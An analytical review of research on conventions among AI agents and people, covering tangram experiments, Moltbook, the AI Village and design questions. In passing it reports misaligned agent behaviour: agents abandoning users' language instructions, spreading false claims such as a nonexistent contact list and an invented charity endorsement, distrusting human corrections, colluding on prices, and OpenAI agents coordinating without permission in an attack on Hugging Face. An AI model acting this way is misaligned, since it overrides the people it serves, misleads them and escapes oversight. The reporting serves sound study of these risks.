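The users of the two losing agents had asked for Go and TypeScript, and nobody had authorised the agents to let a speed test override those instructions. All three agents converged completely, but two of them had stopped doing what their users wanted. Anthropic doesn't say whether those two told their users, or how often such contests took place.

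The losing agents had reason to stop fighting. No outcome could satisfy more than one of the three users' instructions, and further fighting would have hurt all three users. But the agents could have stopped without choosing a language. They could have restored the original program, explained the conflict and waited for the users to decide. The users might have had good reasons that no performance test would measure, such as having a team of programmers who knew only Go.

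## What happens to shared conventions when people and agents form one group?

Copies of one model often choose the same words before they have had any contact, as with the branch names in Anthropic's trial. People's first attempts vary more. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents into the same groups to see whose wording the group would adopt. When there were only a few agents, they came to describe things much as the people did. When agents were a large majority, the people adopted the agents' descriptions. Groups with a more even mix agreed less than groups made up only of people.

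### One figure, forty rounds

Each group had 24 members and played for 40 rounds. In every round, software paired the members at random and showed all of them the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each member described it in one English sentence without seeing their partner's. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a similarity score. A small language model computed the score by turning the two sentences into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. People earned up to 100 yuan in total for high scores.

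The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images, and were told to maximise their points. As in the 2025 naming game, their prompt described a single partner called Player 2. But the group had no list of names to choose from, so it had to invent its convention as well as agree on it. The people knew a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were, if any.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Average similarity in the last round | Change from the all-human group |
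|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4% |

Chen and colleagues describe three outcomes, depending on the share of agents in the group: a few agents help people to agree, a medium share disrupts agreement, and a large share restores it, but with the agents determining which convention the group adopts.

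The study's 127 human participants, all recruited from universities in China, were exactly enough for one group in each of its eight conditions. The first three changes are statistically significant in tests that compare individual members, but those members had been influencing one another for 40 rounds, so the tests can't show how much a second group with the same make-up would have differed.

The drop in the middle is nevertheless fairly well supported. Two more groups with eight agents, run with different instructions, also ended with weak agreement. The gain at 12.5 per cent is much less certain, because it comes from comparing one group with three agents to one group with none.

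The drop may also mean less than "disruption" suggests. The average covers all 276 pairs in a group, whether two people, two agents or one of each. If agents always matched each other at 0.9, people matched each other at 0.7, and a person and an agent matched at 0.4, the group average would be 0.70 with no agents, 0.63 with three, 0.58 with eight, 0.59 with 12 and 0.69 with 18. This is close to what happened, apart from the gain observed with three agents, although nobody in the example has disrupted anyone. The average in the example falls because mixed pairs, which match least often, are most common when the group has similar numbers of people and agents.

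Chen and colleagues don't report the final similarity separately for the three kinds of pair, so we can't tell whether the people in the middle groups failed to agree with one another, or agreed among themselves but differed from the agents.

### Who moved towards whom

To find out who had adapted, the researchers averaged each side's first descriptions and measured how much closer the other side's members had moved to that average by the last round. With three agents, the agents moved further than the people (0.82 compared with 0.58), but three agents are too few for the difference to be significant. In all the groups with more agents, the people moved significantly further.

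This is partly because of who each member met. In the group with 18 agents, a person's next partner was an agent 78 per cent of the time, so anyone who wanted to earn money had good reason to write as the agents did. In the group with three agents, an agent's next partner was a person 91 per cent of the time, so the agents had an incentive to write as the people did.

The group with eight agents is more informative because the people moved further than the agents did, even though an agent met a person 70 per cent of the time and a person met an agent only 35 per cent of the time. The agents had more influence than their numbers would explain, though the measure may exaggerate this. The agents started out alike, so a person who copied one would land close to the agents' average. But an agent that copied one person could still be some way from the average of 16 different descriptions.

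Chen and colleagues also write that agents in this group contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words. This figure is easy to misread, because it is adjusted for the size of the two sides. For each word that was still in use in all of the last five rounds, the researchers counted how often agents and people had used it in its first three rounds. If those counts are u_A and u_H, and the two sides' shares of the group are p_A and p_H, the agents' score for the word is

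s = (u_A/p_A) / (u_A/p_A + u_H/p_H)

A score of 50 per cent means agents and people used the word equally often per head. At 60.7 per cent, an agent used such words about one and a half times as often as a person. But there were twice as many people, so if every word had this score, agents would account for about 44 per cent of the early uses.

The researchers then sorted the descriptions into clusters with similar meanings and scored ideas in the same way. With eight agents, their score for ideas was only about 36 per cent, so they contributed more than their share of the vocabulary but less than their share of the ideas. With 18 agents, the score was 100 per cent.

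### From rabbits to triangles

The groups with three and 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on very different descriptions. With three agents, typical words included "rabbit" and "sit"; with 18, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Chen and colleagues compared all the descriptions from the last five rounds. A language model scored the first three features from 0 to 1.

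| | Group with 3 agents | Group with 18 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with something real | 0.802 | 0.050 |
| Figure described as a whole | 0.685 | 0.353 |
| Figure shown doing something | 0.385 | 0.000 |
| Concreteness of the words (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 2.72 |
| Ideas per ten words | 5.42 | 5.32 |

The agents' writing can't explain all of the fall from 0.802 to 0.050. People wrote a quarter of the descriptions in the second group, so even if every agent scored zero, the people's average would be only 0.20. The people had therefore largely given up analogies. In the first group, scores varied so little that the three agents must have been using analogies too.

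This comparison covers only two groups and one figure. Another group of people could have settled on "a house with a chimney", which would have scored zero for action without any influence from agents. The general contrast is better supported, because it also appears in a study with many more pairs, described below. Chen and colleagues add that geometric descriptions are harder for newcomers to adopt, but they infer this from earlier research on conversation and did not test it with newcomers.

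### Why the agents had so much pull

The paper's explanation has two parts. The agents' first descriptions were much more alike than the people's, so a person who met several agents kept reading nearly the same description. The agents also changed their descriptions less. Between the first and second halves of the game, the similarity between a member's successive descriptions rose by 0.143 for people and by 0.059 for agents, which had been steadier from the start. People also adopted more of their partners' wording in the early rounds.

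Both parts probably depend on the agents being copies of one model. Agents built on different models might have started further apart. Language models are also not steady in every task. In a group search game where players had limited information about one another, groups of models kept switching and overreacted to feedback more than groups of people did (*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, 2026).

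To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues changed the agents but kept their number at eight. The last column shows the agents' score for ideas divided by their score for words, so a higher number means they had more influence on the content relative to the vocabulary.

| Agents | Final similarity | Ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Told to take up the partner's wording | No significant change | 0.342 |
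| Told to keep their own wording | 9.6% lower | 1.304 |
| Smaller model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 0.725 | 0.462 |

Stubborn agents made the group agree less but had more influence on what the group said. This fits the earlier results on committed minorities, although these agents' stubbornness was a matter of degree. Surprisingly, accommodating agents did not improve agreement, even though members who copy their partners should make matching easier. Each condition had only one group, so chance could have hidden an improvement.

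The smaller model had the largest effect. With the same number of agents, the group now reached closer agreement than the all-human group. Chen and colleagues explain that the weaker agents couldn't keep their wording consistent and so had no steady influence, which let the people converge among themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 43 per cent of the pairs in this group consisted of two people. If people matched each other at 0.75, the pairs that included an agent must have averaged about 0.71. The weaker agents must therefore have matched their partners quite well, perhaps because they copied what they had just read. Making a third of the members agents does not disrupt every group, and any threshold has to be measured for the model in question.

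### Pairs of one person and one agent

The smallest possible mixed group is one person and one agent. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing one of ten tangrams so that the other could pick it out. Each pair stayed together for 50 turns, in five blocks that each covered every figure once. The agents ran on GPT-5, and the people, all undergraduates, weren't told what their partner was. The first experiment kept data from 109 people, so its results don't depend on one group.

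| Pair | Correct picks, first block | Correct picks, last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two agents | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| One of each | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

Pairs of people and pairs of agents both learned to understand each other. People soon shortened a description to something like "the ice skater", while agents kept writing long lists of shapes but repeated them so faithfully that they almost never failed. Analogies made up 68 per cent of the descriptions from pairs of people and 5 per cent of those from pairs of agents. So geometric descriptions can work well as a convention, at least for agents, which lose nothing by writing 56 words.

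Mixed pairs improved a little but remained far behind. People often proposed a short name that the agent didn't take up, and they wrote longer messages to agents than to other people. Adaptation went in the same direction in Chen's larger groups. Jones and colleagues also found that people and agents usually repeated more of a description if it had worked the last time. However, when agents described figures to people, there was no significant evidence that the agents' wording depended on whether the person had understood.

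To test whether the failure was a matter of style, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told some agents to use analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Mixed pairs then wrote as briefly as pairs of people and picked correctly slightly more often than before. But they still shared fewer words and made more mistakes than people did, while two agents with the same instructions did very well together. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures, and that the ability to form a convention belongs to the pair rather than to either member.

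Agents can be better partners if their designers start from how people coordinate. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) derives three principles from 3,456 interactions between people, including that a partner should be able to predict the outcome. When paired with people, a language model that used these principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline and 43 per cent more than pairs of people did. The task rewarded smooth interaction rather than shared descriptions, so we don't know whether the approach would help with tangrams.

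### Other mixed groups

The idea that a few machines can help people coordinate predates language models. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people to play a game in networks of 20, where each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. In most networks, simple programs held three of the 20 places. When these bots sat in central positions and occasionally chose at random, the median group solved the problem 55.6 per cent faster. Shirado and Christakis found that people also changed how they played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' own neighbours.

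Three bots in 20 is close to the three agents in 24 that seemed to help in Chen's experiment, but the likely reasons differ. The bots' random moves freed groups that were stuck, whereas Chen's agents mostly went along with the people. The evidence for the older result is also much stronger, since the paper's supplement lists 30 sessions without bots and 20 for each kind of bot.

Bots can also help by changing who interacts with whom, without setting an example. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had bots intervene in people's choice of partners in a public goods game with 1,024 people. Cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent, although it usually declines in such games.

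One recent experiment seems to contradict Chen's finding of weak agreement in the half-and-half group. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a grid of 25 positions. At each position, a participant read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it. After eight rounds, polarisation (the variance of opinions scored −1, 0 or 1) was 0.45 in a network of people and 0.20 in one where half the participants were agents running on Grok. Networks of agents alone averaged 0.36.

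The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each and call the results preliminary. Their 21 agent-only runs give an idea of how much results vary by chance. The published margin of error implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3, which is larger than the gap between the human and mixed networks.

The task also made agreement easier. Gaubert and colleagues replaced each participant after one turn, so nobody had a habit to give up, and they asked participants to write what the group would accept. Two people who used different wordings could count as agreeing if they took the same side. Chen and colleagues' half-and-half groups and Jones and colleagues' mixed pairs had to agree on the description itself, and both did worse than people did without agents.

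### When people think a partner is an AI

After the tangram game, Chen and colleagues showed each person nine of their own exchanges and asked whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. People were about 0.46 points less willing on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how similar the two descriptions were and how close the partner's was to the group's average.

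We can't conclude that people were reluctant to copy a list because they believed an AI wrote it. A strange list of triangles might make someone both suspect an AI and not want to copy the list. Their guesses about which lists came from an AI may also have been wrong.

In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance reversed, and Chen and colleagues conclude that people at first resist agents and then yield to the pressure to conform. But this conclusion compares different groups, and the group with 18 agents included only six people. People adopted their partners' wording more in the first 20 rounds than in the last 20. The six people also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. They may have written what was rewarded, since most of their partners were agents.

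To isolate the effect of what people believe about their partner, an experimenter has to control what they are told. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that did this. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Yasseri and colleagues call the general tendency to cooperate less with machines the "machine penalty".

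A much larger experiment measured this penalty in money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. All the players were people, but the screen labelled some of them as AI to the others, and players did not know their own label. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round.

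About 29 per cent of this gap arose because players with the AI label were left out of more deals. They were part of the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for the others. The rest of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. Players who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering the "human" about 3.3 points and the "AI" about 2.5. The gap showed no clear sign of closing over ten rounds.

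Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little difference either. The gap was £0.160 a round for an independent AI and £0.148 for a delegate. If real agents get the same treatment, the people they represent will bear the cost. Godazgar and colleagues also found that the gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labelled human as when two were labelled AI. Chen similarly found that people were less reluctant where agents were common.

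Labelling a group member as an AI sometimes has no visible effect on cooperation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people play a public goods game with a simple bot, which they described as either a person or an AI. Among 236 people, average contributions out of 100 tokens differed by 0.4 between the two labels, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens. They had expected people to cooperate less when the bot was labelled an AI.

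This is probably because players saw only the group's total. They couldn't tell what the fourth player had given, and couldn't give less to it without giving less to the other two. Mutzner and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to settings with anonymous feedback on the whole group. A label was also unlikely to matter in this game because people's contributions did not differ significantly whether the bot gave everything or nothing. In the bargaining game, by contrast, players could single out the "AI" and keep what they didn't offer it.

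A convention lies somewhere between these two cases. People can see what an agent writes and refuse to copy it, but then they lose the reward for matching. They lose more by refusing when the group has more agents, so revealing which members are agents might help people keep their own wording in a group with eight agents but do little in a group with 18. Chen and colleagues argue that hiding agents' identity suppresses a reluctance that protects people, but they never told participants which members were agents. They could test the argument by repeating their game with true and false labels, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did, and with several groups for each proportion of agents.

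## What has been seen among agents outside the laboratory?

Chen and colleagues knew which members of their groups were people and which were agents, but this is uncertain on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026. Its agents seemed to develop shared beliefs and plans, but people had steered many of them and could also post in their place. Clearer evidence of agents influencing one another comes from the AI Village, where agents from several developers work together in public, and from a July 2026 incident involving agents at OpenAI.

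### A religion on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like discussion site where only agents were supposed to post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Posts soon included manifestos against humanity, claims about a secret language and announcements of a religion called Crustafarianism.

These agents differed from the start. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that their owners write files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so two agents may profess the same creed because their owners had the same idea. Moltbook also supplied instructions, one of which suggested posting about something the agent had "helped your human with today". Li found in those instructions the phrase "my human", which at first appeared in about 17 per cent of posts and looked like slang that the agents had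 developed.

People could also bypass the agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Li also cites the news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to accounts that people used for marketing or showed posts that had never existed.

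Li estimated how often people intervened by measuring how regularly each account posted. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself, and a score above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent above 1.

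This test probably mistakes some independent agents for steered ones. An agent with a 50% chance of posting each time it woke would score 0.71. Moltbook was also shut down for 44 hours in the middle of the two weeks that Li studied. If the shutdown counts as a gap between posts, an agent that posted exactly every four hours the rest of the time would score just over 1. Li treats the shutdown as the main check on the method, but reports in one place that the agents people operated returned first, and in another that the agents running on a schedule did.

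Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral topics and found that none came from an account with clearly regular timing. But only 15 per cent of accounts were that regular, so six accounts picked at random would have a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. The security flaw and the owners' files are better evidence of human influence. They don't show who wrote any particular post, but they mean we can't treat the religion or the manifestos as something the agents worked out among themselves.

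### Replies, imitation and norms

Few of the posts led to a conversation, whoever wrote them. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments responded directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. The software may explain part of the difference, since most agents met by responding to whatever new posts they were shown.

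The evidence on whether agents adapted to one another is mixed. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that the average content of the site soon stabilised while individual posts stayed varied. Agents barely changed in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and none remained influential for long. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them.

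An agent may follow the style of the posts in its prompt without changing how it writes elsewhere. *Got a Secret?* (2026) argues that exposure to a community's posts is enough to influence agents, even if they never adopt its norms as their own. A community can also look uniform because owners with similar interests sent their agents there.

The longest record is in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, for which Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June. They studied 30,076 agents that posted regularly, and used a language model to measure how similar the posts were in meaning. Over the weeks, each agent's posts became less varied and the agents became slightly more alike. Imitation would explain this, but so might changes to the models the agents ran on.

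Owners could apparently slow this narrowing. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that owners of the most original agents tended to give them unusual material and revise it when the posts became repetitive. Other agents also wrote more varied posts in communities where more members were original. None of this establishes cause and effect, because the researchers only observed the agents.

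There is even less evidence of lasting norms. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes a study by Manik and Wang in which posts with potentially risky instructions drew more replies that enforced norms. But developers train many models to warn people about risky instructions, so an agent might write such replies anywhere. To attribute the replies to a norm on Moltbook, researchers would have to show that the same agents write them less often when they see the same posts elsewhere.

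### Shared mistakes in the AI Village

The AI Village is much smaller and easier to follow. AI Digest, a project that tracks AI capabilities, started it in April 2025 with four agents and gives the group a new goal every few weeks, such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent has its own computer and internet access, and that all of them share a group chat. People could join the chat at first, but the operators later closed it to them. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by 2026, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day.

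The agents are better at adding tasks than at dividing them up. When the operators asked for ideas that would use human helpers, Claude Opus 4 proposed a global artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 reduced it to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a story told across continents, and OpenAI's o3 was designing a flowchart and a dashboard. They praised each other's suggestions, and the project became too large to carry out. Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, a single agent working on one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group.

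There is good evidence that the agents copy one another. In a contest to play the most games, they announced in a shared chat which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the contest without the chat, each agent kept playing the first game it had found. This comparison makes the evidence stronger than that from most field observations.

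The agents copy mistakes in the same way. While the group was organising an event, o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Every other agent accepted that the list was real, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Tekofsky attributes this to sycophantic agreement. The operators eventually removed o3 after it repeatedly spread false information.

The group's memory can make such errors permanent. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its notes, and it shortens them when they get too long. Kozobarich notes that the notes tend to keep conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons behind them, so an agent may treat a guess as a fact in a later session. In one project, the agents offered a benefits calculator to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. They recorded the reply as support for the calculator, and by the end of the campaign they were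 telling others that the charity's staff used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

### When agents correct one another

Agents in the Village often catch their own mistakes within a session by checking their logs, but they find it harder to correct one another. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, but Sonnet denied it, even after Opus 4.6 produced timestamped records. Some of the other agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5, though it had been right, then apologised for spreading unverified information.

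This resembles the experiments in which agents gave up correct answers when their peers disagreed, except that these agents had records that could have settled the matter. The possibility of sabotage also gave them reason to distrust one another, and sometimes led them to see deception where there was none. DeepSeek interpreted GPT-5's untidy indentation as a coded message, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

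Human corrections usually work, but the agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, they took it as an attempt to deceive them, because their logs recorded that they had searched for the document and discussed it. In another case, they expelled an agent after a technical failure and kept to their decision even after an administrator confirmed that the failure was real.

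Both accounts focus on striking events, so we can't tell how often the agents correct one another successfully. Tekofsky also found that models from late 2025 were more truthful and stayed on task longer than earlier ones. But the saboteur game involved Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so newer models evidently still made this kind of mistake as a group.

### Coordination that nobody had planned

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, with Redwood Research in August.

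Not every agent went along with the group. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another skipped a step it thought unethical but otherwise continued. A third asked the group for consent before contacting an outsider, and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it. This kind of restraint was rare, and the investigators found no agent that had tried to alert a person.

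The veto is a clear example of negotiation because one agent made a proposal, another rejected it and gave a reason, and the first complied. The agents also developed ways of asking others to wait or stop, but they sometimes ignored these conventions and came into conflict.

Another convention was to set up an inbox where other agents could leave messages. At least one agent copied the idea after seeing an inbox, but others seem to have invented it independently. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, notes that similar instructions or shared training could have led them to the same idea, much as copies of one model chose the same branch name in Anthropic's trial. Simon also reports the investigators' warning that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated.

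### Which experimental results have a counterpart?

Some patterns from the experiments have appeared in these cases, but others have not.

| Pattern in experiments | Closest observation in the field |
|---|---|
| Agents adopt a convention that nobody imposed | Inboxes among OpenAI's agents; community norms on Moltbook, though studies disagree |
| Agents accept errors or give up correct answers | The contact list and the withdrawn report in the AI Village |
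| Agents make rules and sometimes keep them | Vetoes and requests to wait among OpenAI's agents |
| Agents haggle over a price | None in these cases, though Anthropic's staff market comes close |
| A group develops a preference that its members lack | None |
| A committed minority overturns a convention | None |
| The outcome changes with the number of agents | None |

The matches are looser than they appear in the table because conditions in the field differ in several ways at once. Agents have different histories and often run on different models, and many have owners who can change their instructions at any time. There is usually no comparison group. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, did not verify that the accounts were agents and had no similar human site for comparison. Tekofsky describes the AI Village as "an existence proof, not a controlled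 experiment". It has only one copy of each model, so a habit may come from the model or from what that copy happened to record.

For the same reason, the absence of a pattern in the field does not contradict an experiment that found it. Unlike agents in the naming game, those on Moltbook get no reward for matching. They also keep rereading files in which their owners describe who they are, so it would be surprising if they converged as quickly.

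A collective bias would be especially hard to detect on Moltbook. Researchers would have to know what each agent preferred before it met the others, and an owner may already have set that preference.

In part of Li's data, four Moltbook accounts wrote about a third of all the comments, almost all of them on one day. The accounts often commented on the same post within seconds of one another, which suggests that scripts controlled them. They do not seem to have been promoting a single alternative, as a committed minority does, because their comments were more varied than those of other accounts.

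## What can this research contribute to the design of coexistence with AI?

Baronchelli's claim moves from a description of agents to advice about living with them. He and his co-authors give the argument for this in pieces, across several papers and statements. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Agents will interact in large numbers.
2. A test of one agent doesn't reveal how a group will behave.
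3. What groups of agents settle on affects people.
4. People who want to live well with AI must therefore design for groups as well as for single agents.

The premises are supported well enough to justify testing agents in groups. They are less useful for deciding what to do with the results, and they do not determine which agreements people should accept.

### How far the argument holds

Agents will plausibly interact in large numbers, but this is still a forecast. Anthropic thinks exchanges between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone knows how to make them go well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare and often tightly controlled. Moltbook later attracted very large numbers of agents, though most of them barely talked to one another.

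The forecast also depends on decisions people have yet to make. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva argue that nobody has to deploy agents on a large scale. They want governments and companies to ask first whether doing so is a good idea, especially in defence, infrastructure and the life sciences.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call an economy of agents permeable if events in it can spread to the human economy. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge by default, because no single actor controls the outcome and keeping the two economies apart would require many parties to coordinate.

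Tests of a single agent can sometimes predict how a group will behave. The usual tests, such as asking a fresh agent for its first choice, aren't enough, since some naming-game populations settled on the word that their members had disfavoured. But Flint and colleagues predicted such outcomes by combining a table of a single model's answers with a simulation of random encounters. Prediction is probably harder for agents that write to each other freely, because nobody can list every conversation they might have.

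The evidence that group outcomes affect people is uneven. Nobody is better or worse off if 24 agents choose the letter M. In the simulated market with two pricing agents, monopoly prices would have cost customers more than the sellers gained, but a formula stood in for the customers. Real people in the tangram groups did adopt the agents' way of writing, though the group where this went furthest had only six people in it. Harm is easier to find outside the laboratory. Examples include the attack on Hugging Face and the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of the US stock market to which automated trading programs contributed.

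Even if all three premises are true, the remedy does not have to be applied to the group. In Anthropic's experiment in which agents disputed the choice of programming language, truces became the usual outcome when the agents ran on Mythos 5 instead of an older model, although Anthropic had added no new rules or institutions. But Anthropic could discover this difference only by setting three agents against each other. The argument therefore supports testing groups more strongly than it supports any particular way of designing them.

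### Which agreements should people accept?

Even if researchers could predict exactly what any group of agents would agree on, they still wouldn't know whether people should go along with it. *Technohybridism* (2026) addresses part of this problem. A pattern can be common without being correct. It starts to count as a norm when people expect it of one another, so that anyone who departs from it has to explain why.

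A norm in this sense can still be a bad one. Anthropic's selling agents agreed on minimum prices, and each could probably expect the others to object if it undercut them. Their customers would have good reason to reject the arrangement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats norms as technologies that help people live together, which suggests judging a norm by how well it solves the problem it exists for. But minimum prices solve the sellers' problem very well, so we also need to consider whose problem a norm solves when we judge it.

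Wide acceptance also doesn't show that a norm is good. Baronchelli deliberately leaves aside which norms would be desirable, but he warns that a group left to itself may not settle on the best one. An option's usefulness may have little effect on whether the group adopts it, unless it is much more useful than the others. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), norms that emerge without oversight can become entrenched and exclude agents that don't conform.

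The argument therefore needs a standard for acceptable agreements. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. They favour this over adding up people's preferences, partly because a majority may want something it has no right to. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could deserve a veto.

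Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two tests of whether such an agreement is fair. The less demanding one asks whether everyone gains compared with a starting position that was itself fair. The more demanding one, towards which they lean, asks whether one could justify the terms to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Three agreements from the experiments fare very differently:

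| Agreement | Does everyone affected gain? | Could anyone reasonably reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal catch limits on a shared lake | Yes, compared with an empty lake | Probably not, if all have the same needs |
| Minimum prices among sellers | No, customers lose | Yes, the customers |
| A speed test to choose the programming language | Perhaps, compared with endless sabotage | Yes, the two users whose agents gave up their instructions |

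Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if people fail to agree, AI systems could follow the norms that people would hypothetically have accepted, or each party could run its own system where this hardly affects anyone else. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when a system does affect others, but hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. Collusion and overuse of a shared resource are among the cases that affect others. The proposal also assumes that agents would follow the agreed standards, which the experiments on rules haven't shown.

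### Steering norms

Baronchelli studies how norms form and where the process is likely to go wrong. He distinguishes three sources of norms: governments, informal institutions such as universities and journals, and people adjusting to one another.

Governments may misjudge a new technology. The British Locomotive Act of 1865 limited cars to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to carry a red flag in front of them. It stayed in force for 31 years. Universities and journals can act faster, but they tend to copy whichever institution moved first or has the most prestige. Norms that emerge spontaneously may appear suddenly, after several alternatives have competed for a long time.

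He recommends that governments and institutions base their decisions on open, inclusive and transparent public debate. This will be difficult to do in time because, as he also observes, AI develops much faster than norms usually form.

Designers can impose norms on agents, let norms emerge, or start with a few rules and let agents develop them. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes several attempts to steer this process. Woodgate and colleagues guided agents towards norms that reduce inequality, using the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Tzeng and colleagues found that agents enforced norms faster through direct messages or hints than through punishment alone.

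Flint Ashery and colleagues note that tipping points could help societies solve shared problems, but that someone could also exploit them for social control. An estimate of how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention is equally useful for both purposes. Using tipping points to steer norms therefore requires a legitimate way of choosing the goal, which research on how tipping points work can't supply.

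### Building institutions

Anthropic puts more emphasis on institutions. People coordinate with the help of reputation, courts and hard-to-fake signals of good faith. Agents' training data covers all of these, but in Anthropic's experiments the agents often didn't apply that information. Anthropic therefore wants environments that put social pressure on agents, and systems redesigned for participants that can copy and improve themselves.

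Tomašev and colleagues give the most detailed plan. They imagine two agents that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other compensates it with a special currency, which the first can spend on a later request. If every user starts with the same amount, the agents have equal purchasing power. The aim is to pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user would prefer what another ended up with, including any unspent currency, to their own share.

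A small example shows how the test works. Two users have 100 credits each. The room is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben, so Ana takes it and pays Ben t credits. Ana doesn't envy Ben if

70 + 100 − t ≥ 100 + t

which means that t is at most 35. Ben doesn't envy Ana if

100 + t ≥ 40 + 100 − t

which means that t is at least 20. Any payment from 20 to 35 passes. But if Ben's agent is a poor negotiator and accepts 5, he has 105 credits, while Ana's room and remaining 95 credits would be worth 135 to him.

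Equal budgets therefore don't protect a user with a weak agent. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that such a market could neglect people who have no agent or don't want one to take part.

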